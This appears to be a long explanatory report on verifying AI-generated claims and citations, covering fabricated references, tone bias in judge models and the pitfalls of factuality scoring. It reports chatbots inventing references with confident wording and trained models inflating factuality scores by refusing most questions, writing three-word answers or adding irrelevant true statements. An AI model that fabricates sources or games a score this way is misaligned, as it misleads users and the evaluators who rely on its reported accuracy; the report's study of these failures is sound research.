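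A correct reference can still differ from its database record. Medical databases often shorten authors' first names to initials, and an article can have one year for its online version and another for print. Differences like these, along with other noise in the records, led bibtex-updater to flag 37.5% of real biomedical references. On a cleaner set of older papers, the figure was 11.2%, although the program returned no verdict on most of them.

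Machine-learning conferences disagree on whether wrong details make a citation "hallucinated". ICML 2026 told its area chairs to use the word only if they could find no document with a similar title. ICLR 2026 also applied it to real works with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". When Kim and colleagues rescored their tools, bibtex-updater with Claude led under the broad definition, but bibtex-updater alone led when flagging a real work with wrong details counted as a false accusation. Reporting "no such source" and "wrong details" separately is clearer.

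### Does the source support the claim?

The checker has to open the source and find the passage that bears on the claim, searching the full text because an abstract can omit the conditions under which a result holds. The checker then compares the passage with the claim and records the page or paragraph number. If the source contains nothing on the point, the citation fails, even if another source supports the claim.

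The checker searches the source for a distinctive run of words from the quotation, then compares the whole quotation with the original. Omitted words can matter as much as invented ones. The Nobel article gives radiation as the "likely" cause of Curie's death, so a quotation that left out "likely" would make the claim sound more certain than it is. The checker also has to confirm who wrote or said the quoted words, because a judge, for example, may quote a lawyer's argument to reject it.

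A tool that retrieves real documents can still misreport them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this type hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Hobbs and Hinson describe a subtler mistake by their own company, which sent an unchecked AI-drafted message crediting a lawyer with winning an appeal that he had only written about.

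Software can help check whether a cited source supports a claim. On claims from Wikipedia paired with their cited sources, Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored 81.9% in balanced accuracy, and the best published systems scored 87.1%. At that accuracy, a checker can flag suspicious citations for someone to read, but a passing result doesn't prove that the source supports the claim.

### Is it a good source for that claim?

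A source can contain the claim and still be weak evidence for it. The checker asks who wrote it, how they knew, whether it is current and whether it covers the same case. A study of mice is weak evidence for a dose in people, and a company's press release is weak evidence that its own product is safe. If a source repeats another one, the checker should go back to the original. The checker also looks for retractions of medical papers and for later rulings that overturned a cited legal ruling.

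This question requires more judgement than the other three. A language model may also have a narrow range of sources to choose from. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) notes that chatbots draw on forums and social media, and that their scientific content comes mostly from freely available articles, which make up only 30 to 50% of published studies.

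### References in answers about health

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, BMJ Open, 2026). Two experts in each field rated the 250 answers and judged 49.6% of them problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"). Answers on vaccines and cancer were the best, and those on nutrition were the worst.

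The references were poor, with a median completeness score of 40% and the middle half of scores between 20% and 67%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The chatbots answered in a consistently confident tone and declined only two of the 250 questions.

The team tested models from early 2025 with prompts designed to push them toward misinformation or bad advice, so these figures don't measure how today's chatbots handle ordinary health questions. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the questions resembled common searches and familiar online tropes, but they were harder than a random sample would have been.

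Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) reports fabrication rates of 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions about a skin condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which avoids fabrication but leaves the reader with nothing to check. Fabrication rates also depend on the topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific subjects with a broad consensus.

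The BMJ Open audit is also an example of a real source cited for a claim it does not support. ScienceUpFirst's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, a short summary of the audit, states that the chatbots gave "accurate, error-free scientific references in only 40% of cases". But the 40% in the audit's abstract is the median completeness score. If every reference scored 40%, the median would still be 40%, but no reference would be error-free. A reader who checked only that the audit exists and contains the number 40 would miss the mistake.

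### The cost in court

Court filings offer the best record of the consequences of bad citations, because judges and opposing lawyers check the citations and the decisions are public. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries in November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson. It includes decisions that deal with content hallucinated by generative AI, and in some of them AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database relies partly on contributions from the public, so it is incomplete. Its total is cumulative, but Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the quarterly number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

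LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms, classified 3,609 documented errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Checking only whether each case exists could therefore miss nearly half of the errors. One filing can contain several kinds of error. For a Kansas appeal in January 2026, Charlotin lists three fabricated cases, two misrepresented ones and one that had been overturned.

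In a Louisiana personal injury case, a lawyer's filing cited real rulings, but Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found that seven quotations attributed to them were either absent from the rulings or misrepresented them. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk had caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. In May 2026 the judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

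A California appeals court imposed a heavier penalty, fining a lawyer $5,000 over one nonexistent case. LawDistrict puts the total of recorded fines above $1.15 million, which excludes the time that courts and opposing parties spend searching for rulings that don't exist. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

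Judges have made the same mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary restraining order cited a nonexistent appeal ruling, quoted invented legislative text and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said they hadn't affected the legal reasoning. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected that explanation and vacated the injunction in the case, which it assigned to another judge.

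## How tone sways the people and models that check

The tone of a text can distort how people and models check it. Confident wording can persuade a person that a claim isn't worth looking up, and a judge model can mark a correct answer as wrong because it opens with "I'm not sure, but". Researchers call the human side of this problem overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define it in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities, which includes accepting a wrong answer. They treat it as a behaviour, separate from the feeling of trust, so experiments can measure it by recording what people do.

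### Readers in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models word wrong answers confidently and how often people rely on that wording. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024, on 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five certain and five uncertain, to get the models to express certainty or uncertainty in their own answers.

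Three crowdworkers per language rated GPT-4o's markers, and the researchers sorted them into weak ("it could be"), moderate ("it is likely") and strong ("it is definitely"). Agreement was modest, with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) ranging from 0.26 in Mandarin to 0.45 in English. Raters disagreed most about whether a marker was moderate or strong, which matters because the main result counts only the strong ones. A phrase and its translation could also fall into different categories. "It is likely" was classed as moderate in English, but "Es ist wahrscheinlich" was classed as weak in German.

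GPT-4o's overconfidence rate, here the share of answers with a strengthener that were wrong, was 15.22% across the five languages, ranging from about 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In the Curie passage the rate is zero, because the only strengthener, "undoubtedly", belongs to a true claim. The Kraków error is a plain statement, so the rate doesn't count it. A text can therefore have an overconfidence rate of zero and still contain errors that sound certain.

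To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs, which matched English with French, German or Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question was followed by the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. Participants chose whether to use the AI's response or look the answer up later.

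Multiplying the two rates gives the overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × overconfidence rate

In English this is 0.6634 × 11.26%, or 7.47%. Of every 1,000 English answers with a strengthener, readers would rely on about 75 that are wrong. The table gives GPT-4o's figures.

| Language | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, answers with a strengthener | Reliance on strengtheners | Overreliance risk |
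|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.04% | 11.26% | 66.34% | 7.47% |
| French | 23.68% | 15.97% | 54.54% | 8.71% |
| German | 22.17% | 15.42% | 61.90% | 9.55% |
| Japanese | 22.92% | 14.85% | 78.91% | 11.72% |

An overconfidence rate is hard to interpret without the overall error rate. GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used a strengthener than it was overall, so its strengtheners were some indication that an answer was right. Llama 3.1 8B's use of strengtheners had almost no relation to its accuracy. In German, for instance, it got about 77% of all questions wrong, and the same share of those it answered with a strengthener.

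The comparison between languages is rough. GPT-4o produced a usable marker for only 29% of the English prompts but 89% of the French ones, and the researchers dropped the rest. They also calculated risk by combining errors on exam questions with reliance on geography trivia, assuming that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Participants in the experiment couldn't see the answers, so correctness couldn't affect their reliance, but a reader who sees the answer may recognise some of the mistakes.

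Most surprisingly, the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Weak markers should make readers more careful, and they made up most (59%) of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that readers discount a hedge as a sign of doubt. A hedge may therefore prompt less checking in Japanese than in English.

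The study also cites a 2024 experiment by Kaitlyn Zhou and others in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers with strengtheners. In their experiment on capital cities, described in the first section, people had relied on the two about equally. If either result holds, deleting "undoubtedly" from a text wouldn't make its readers more careful.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

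An answer can also persuade by giving reasons. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the design and analysis before they collected data. They had 308 US adults each answer eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, participants saw a response from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search elsewhere.

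The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This was because the team had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that drop.

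Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

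Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, participants who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none, so most answers were wrong in both groups. Participants chose whether to click, so the gap may only reflect that more careful people clicked more.

### When people question a chatbot

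Hedges seem to have a much weaker effect outside the laboratory. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections of real conversations, along with the user's next message after each answer. A language model classified these messages, and 368,644 of them followed an answer that the user could have checked. Users questioned 28.7% of these checkable answers, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or by disputing the answer ("challenging").

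When an answer contained a hedge or similar sign of uncertainty, the ratio of checking to carrying on was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to carrying on was 4% higher, after adjustment for topic, length, model and other factors. Both effects are much smaller than the gap between plain and hedged openings in the capital-city experiment.

Experiments and records of real conversations measure different things. An experimenter decides who sees which wording, so a large difference in behaviour must come from the wording. But the participants had little at stake, and the screen offered them the option of looking the answer up. Real conversations have real stakes, but a model may hedge more on difficult questions, and users may question those answers because of the difficulty rather than the hedge. The records also omit anything that happens outside the chat, so someone who notices a hedge,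 consults an encyclopedia and then changes the topic counts as having accepted the answer. The study of these records shows that a hedge seldom leads people to question the chatbot itself, but not how often they check elsewhere.

The classification adds some uncertainty. In a sample, one reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many such replies the model failed to label.

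Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers contained phrases appealing to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained web addresses. Correcting for the phrase detector's mistakes lowers the first figure to about 21%, and the saved records may have lost some links. The gap is still very wide, so users often saw a mention of a source without a link they could open, which is what helped people catch errors in the Theta experiment.

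### Judge models and hedged answers

A hedge can affect a judge model's verdict even when the model has been given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test of this called EMBER. In its main part, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was right. The researchers prepared 2,000 answers in three versions: plain, with a strengthener and with a hedge. All three versions stated the same facts, so the judge should have given them the same verdict.

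The table shows the results for answers that GPT-4 had written, 844 of them right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right, plain: accepted | Right, strengthener: accepted | Right, hedge: accepted | Wrong, plain: rejected | Wrong, hedge: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
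| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five judges reject more answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. The fifth, GPT-4 Turbo, slightly favoured hedged answers. The four judges' extra rejections of wrong answers came from their bias against hedges, not from better judging. Most judges also accepted slightly fewer right answers when they contained strengtheners, so plain statements did best overall.

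Larger models were generally steadier. With Llama 3 8B, right answers lost 47 points when they included a hedge, but with the 70B version they lost only 3. Size didn't guarantee steadiness, though, since they still lost 19 points with GPT-4o, which was among the strongest models of its time.

People did much better on the same task. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers, 87.3% on those with strengtheners and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of tone. But judging by these results and the trivia experiments, people seem to follow tone when they are deciding whether to look something up, and much less once they have the answer to compare.

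EMBER's other part gave judges two answers, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. When the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one was plain, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, and GPT-4o's from 93.3% to 88.3%. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger GPT model to a weaker one 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut that to 22.8%. A developer who used such a judge to choose between models would penalise the one that hedged.

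### Newer judges

The judges EMBER tested are all old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. To test tone, they made the better answer in each of 351 pairs less assertive and the worse one more assertive, then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong.

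Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9% of its correct choices, Kimi K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.3%. Four small models trained specifically as judges changed between 26.3% and 68.4% of theirs, so a specialised judge isn't necessarily safer.

Ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for part of the lower figures. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times but from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2% of its 4,504 judgements. The pairs test general answer quality, not the truth of single claims, and the newest judges date from 2025.

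Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, ran a test closer to fact-checking. They had 11 open models, including Gemma 4, compare claims from scientific papers with a table or figure. A language model had reworded the claims in several styles. In the cautious style, for example, "46.6% of participants" became "approximately 46.6% of participants". Each model checked each claim ten times, and the researchers used the share of "support" verdicts as the model's probability of support.

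Accuracy mostly held steady, but cautious wording raised the probability of support in every model. It rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for claims that the evidence supported and by 2 to 9 points for claims that the evidence refuted. Some of this increase is reasonable, because a word like "approximately" makes a claim easier to satisfy. Four researchers reviewed a sample of rewrites in several styles and judged that only 81.8% had kept the original meaning.

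Hedges made most of EMBER's judges reject correct answers, while cautious wording made these models more willing to accept refuted claims. This is probably because "I'm not sure" describes the speaker, while "approximately" loosens the claim. Adding a fixed amount to every hedged claim's score therefore won't correct for tone, and each judge needs a test on its own task.

How much a confident tone sways a judge also depends on how the judge is set up. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compares three set-ups after making one candidate answer sound more confident. The more confident tone shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.04 to 0.11 in the baseline set-up, 0.08 to 0.14 in the most sensitive and no more than 0.02 in the least sensitive.

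### Keeping tone away from the checker

The simplest way to keep tone from swaying checkers is to give them only the evidence and the self-contained claim, without the original prose or any words that signal confidence or doubt. A hedge should stay only if the claim would not hold without it.

Removing the prose also removes its explanations and formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose answers with headings, bold type and similar markup over plain prose with identical content 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared the same pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average.

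Some checking prompts remove this protection. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) includes one that asks for self-contained claims, then shows the verifier the full response alongside each one. The full response can clear up an ambiguous name, but it also brings back the tone. Claimify adds the missing context to the claim in square brackets, which clears up the ambiguity without bringing back the tone.

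The checker shouldn't know who wrote the text either. In JudgeBiasBench, adding a line about the writer's gender to the better answer reversed 18.9% of o4-mini's correct choices, and a line about race reversed 25.5%, compared with 10.3% for tone. The judge may have marked the answer down for including an irrelevant sentence, but removing the writer's details would have prevented that too. The chatbot's name should also be removed, since earlier research found that models may favour their own output. A source named inside the claim has to stay because it is part of what needs checking.

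Human checkers need the same precautions. One person can rate the tone while another checks the facts. Someone working alone can list the claims, wait a day and then check them from the list. Since most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a source, the form for recording verdicts should require a link and a quoted passage before it accepts "supported" or "refuted".

### Testing a judge on the Kraków claim

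Anyone planning to use a judge model can test whether tone affects it by rewording a claim and keeping the evidence the same. The test needs a true claim as well as the false one. A judge that rejects every hedged claim would reject the false Kraków claim because of the hedge, not the evidence, and this would show only when it also rejected the true Warsaw version.

The table gives the correct verdicts for two pieces of evidence: a page stating that Curie was born in Warsaw, and a page about her prizes that doesn't mention her birthplace.

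| Claim given to the judge | Page giving Warsaw | Page about her prizes |
|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Kraków." | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| "I think Marie Curie was born in Kraków." | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| "Marie Curie was undoubtedly born in Kraków." | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | Supported | Not enough evidence |
| "I think Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | Supported | Not enough evidence |
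| "Marie Curie was undoubtedly born in Warsaw." | Supported | Not enough evidence |

The judge's instructions should tell it to assess the birthplace, not the speaker's state of mind. The rewording must also leave the claim unchanged, which rules out "in or around Kraków". *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt to check for this, which asks a model whether the original and reworded claims answer the same yes-or-no question. Of 191,817 claims reworded in an authoritative tone, 97.2% passed.

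The prize page is the harder half of the test. It doesn't settle the question, so the word "undoubtedly" can more easily sway a judge towards "supported".

A single changed verdict proves little, because a judge can give different verdicts on identical input. Judging each version several times shows how much the verdicts vary by chance. The test should cover a few hundred claims from the relevant field, about half of them true, and count the changes in each direction separately.

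Suppose that adding a hedge to 200 claims changes 15 verdicts, 12 of them from "supported" to something else and 3 the other way. McNemar's test, which JudgeBiasBench also uses, compares the two counts, b and c:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|12 − 3| − 1)² / 15 ≈ 4.27

A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely, so this judge is probably biased against hedges.

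Rewriting the judge's instructions may not stop it from penalizing hedges. EMBER tested several prompting methods, and some reduced the effect but none removed it. A judge that still penalizes hedges shouldn't see them, and it shouldn't assess claims whose hedges have to stay. Otherwise hedged claims would look less accurate than they are, which would distort any comparison of tone with accuracy.

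## Turning verdicts into a score, and how far to trust it

The simplest score for a checked text is its factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported. The Curie passage was split into six claims, and five were supported, so its factual precision is 5/6, or 0.83.

Precision on its own favours short answers. The single sentence "Marie Curie was born in 1867" has a precision of 1, while a list of thirty facts with two mistakes scores lower. F1@K corrects for this by also counting how many facts the text gets right. If a text makes T claims, S of them supported, and a full answer would contain about K facts, then:

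precision = S / T

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of its two values. With K = 8, the Curie passage has a recall of 5/8, or 0.625, and an F1@K of 0.71. The one-sentence text has a recall of 1/8 and an F1@K of 0.22.

K has no established correct value. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used 20 for biographies, the median number of claims in an earlier batch of models' answers. A different batch would have a different median. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered one model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33. The same change would lower the Curie passage's score from 0.91 to 0.29.

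### Five training methods under one score

An October 2026 study by Amatya and colleagues was designed to test training methods, but it also tests the scores thoroughly. They tried to reproduce the published results of five methods for training a language model to be more factual (FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH), but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then applied all five to one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each version with the original, or base, model on about 490 biographies and 250 other factual requests. They used VeriScore to extract the claims and check each one against ten web search results.

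Scoring choices changed the results more than training did. Only two results beat the base model by a statistically significant margin. One was an artifact of very short answers. The other was a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after the team removed irrelevant claims, and it was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

The short answers came from FAITH, whose training data consists of brief replies to quiz questions. When asked for a biography, the trained model typically wrote about three words. Its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the base model. It still had the highest precision of all the versions, 0.374, but its F1@K was below 0.04.

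On the other requests, most of FAITH's replies contained no claims. VeriScore gives such replies a precision of 0, which brought FAITH's average down to 0.101. Excluding them raised the average to 0.781. Neither average shows how often FAITH made no claims, so a reader needs both the share of replies without claims and the precision of the rest.

Refusals can inflate a score in the same way when it covers only the questions a model attempts. Scored this way, the released KnowRL model got 5.71% on 500 hard questions from SimpleQA, up from 2.00% before training, which matches the published gain. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

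A model can also raise its score with true statements that nobody asked for. One FactGRPO version, asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This reply scored 0.93 on the reward's factuality term, which can't quite reach 1. Adding "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Radium is a chemical element" to the Curie passage would likewise raise its precision from 0.83 to 0.88 without fixing the Kraków error.

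For the versions that answered at length, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. VeriScore also counted near-duplicates and bare song titles toward the score. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove the irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the other requests. These drops are probably too large, because the filter removed too many claims. In a later audit, people agreed that 99% of the claims it kept were relevant, but that only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

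Precision changed most when the team rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. It fell by about twenty points for every version that wrote at length. The base model went from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported.

The drop was uneven and changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the base model to above it, FactGRPO by a significant margin. A team that checked the same texts only against Wikipedia could have concluded that FactGRPO works. Neither ranking is obviously right, because Wikipedia leaves out many true details of a person's life and a web search can turn up pages that repeat a mistake.

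Scores also vary between repeated runs. Two runs of VeriScore produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate test with another checker, two scores for the same model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points. The uncertainty was wide enough to cover the 2.7-point gain that the team had first measured for FactAlign's released model. To check whether the gain was real, the team scored that model and its base together on the same 190 prompts in one session. The gain was again 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.2.

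### Claims that the evidence can't settle

Calculating precision requires a rule for claims judged "not enough evidence". VeriScore, as Amatya and colleagues used it, counts these claims as unsupported, so a true claim with no page to support it lowers precision as much as a false one. The alternative is to leave these claims out of the calculation.

Whether to count unsettled claims matters a lot for obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from an article and compared them with Wikipedia. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, it classified 68.4% of claims as supported, 1.2% as refuted and 30.5% as unsettled. Precision is therefore about 68% if unsettled claims are counted and about 98% if they are excluded.

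Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of claims that were true. The first would be accurate only if every unsettled claim were false, and the second only if unsettled claims were true as often as settled ones. Unsettled claims are probably true less often, because a model that invents details will often invent ones that no encyclopedia mentions.

If a checker found nothing about Curie's professorship, the passage would have four supported claims, one refuted and one unsettled. It would score 0.67 if the unsettled claim is counted in the total and 0.80 if it is left out. Reporting the three counts takes no more room than reporting the score, and lets readers apply either rule.

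### When errors are rare

So far we have assumed that the verdicts are correct. A checker's mistakes matter most when a text is largely accurate, because the checker then has many more true claims to flag wrongly than false claims to catch.

Suppose a text contains 1,000 claims and 50 of them are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 6% of the true ones.

| | Really false | Really true | Total |
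|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 40 | 57 | 97 |
| Passed by the checker | 10 | 893 | 903 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The checker reports an error rate of 9.7%, nearly twice the real 5%, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

These invented rates are optimistic. Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore, a commercial system, on claims with a document supplied. Averaged over eleven datasets, it caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18.1% of supported ones. At those rates, the same text would get about 211 flags, only 39 of them correct, and an apparent error rate of 21%.

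Anyone who knows both rates can work backwards. Call the real error rate p, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f. The flagged share q is made up of the false claims that the checker catches and the true ones that it wrongly rejects:

q = c × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the real error rate:

p = (q − f) / (c − f) = (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.05

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It estimates the total number of false claims but doesn't identify which of the 97 flagged claims are false, so an editor still has to read all 97.

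The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 4%, the same 97 flags would give an error rate of 7.5%, and if it were 8%, they would give 2.4%. Above 9.7%, the formula gives a negative number. The catch rate matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 5% to 5.8%.

The two rates depend on the text, so they can't be borrowed from a benchmark. GauntletScore wrongly rejected 4% of supported claims on one of its eleven datasets and 40% on another. The rates have to come from claims of the same kind as those being scored, run through the same checker, with people supplying the right answers.

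### How many claims people need to label

To measure the false-alarm rate, f, people label a random sample of claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the evaluator calculates the share of true claims the checker rejected. With 200 true claims in the sample, uncertainty in f alone gives the 5% estimate a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points, and with 1,000 the margin is about 2 points. At this error rate, a random sample with 1,000 true claims would also contain about 50 false ones, enough to measure the catch rate.

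But someone who has labelled 1,050 random claims from a text can count the false ones and know the error rate to within about 1.3 points without any correction. The correction is worth the trouble only if the same checker will then be used on far more claims of the same kind, for example in a monthly comparison of several models.

For a single text, people can label fewer claims by checking all 97 flagged ones and a random 300 of the 903 that passed. They find the 40 false claims among the flagged ones and should find about three among the 300, which scales up to about ten in all 903. The estimated share of false claims is then near 5%, with a margin of roughly one point, from fewer than 400 labels. The labeling also produces a list of real errors to fix.

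People make mistakes too. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, using the same search results as the checker but without seeing its verdicts. The sample had 50 claims from each of the six versions of the model, spread evenly over supported and unsupported, relevant and irrelevant. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed only 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim.

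Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of claims. It was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. The base model's precision on biographies, for example, was 0.351. If the audit's figures applied to it, 97% of the accepted 35.1% and 35% of the rejected 64.9% would have support, or roughly 57% of all claims. That estimate shouldn't replace the published score, because the audit mixed six versions and two kinds of request, and the 97% and 65% leave out claims that divided the annotators. Still, a checker can agree with people on 84% of a balanced sample and be about twenty points off on the overall score.

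### Mistakes that cancel

Errors in both directions can offset each other. Saeed and Razniewski asked a person to review 99 of their judge model's verdicts on claims checked against Wikipedia, 33 each of supported, refuted and unsettled, and correct any that were wrong. The person's totals were 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unsettled. Agreement on the supported and unsettled claims was 87.9% to 93.9%. Because the supported total changed by only four, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel and that their overall figures are robust. In a smaller review of 30 verdicts based on other websites, the supported total rose from 10 to 13.

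Claims moving into and out of "supported" do cancel out in this sample, but that depends on its mix of verdicts. The agreement rates correspond to 29 and 31 claims out of 33. At least six claims must therefore have moved into "supported", at most four of them from "not enough evidence" and the rest from "refuted". Refuted claims made up a third of the sample but only 1.2% of the verdicts on GPT-5 mini's articles. With so few refuted claims in the articles, hardly any can move into "supported" to replace those that drop out.

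Applying the agreement rates to the real mix of verdicts suggests that the 68.4% is too high, by between a fraction of a point and about eight points. One annotator and 33 claims per verdict are too few to narrow that range. The annotator also saw the judge's verdict before giving an opinion, which tends to raise agreement.

Even if mistaken verdicts in opposite directions cancelled out perfectly, only the total would be correct. A reader checking a particular claim could still get the wrong verdict.

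### What developers report

AI companies publish error rates for their own models, mostly in system cards, the documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. A language model with web access extracted the claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. The results are below.

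| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows that GPT-5 with thinking gave almost as many correct facts per answer as o3, so it didn't cut its errors mainly by saying less.

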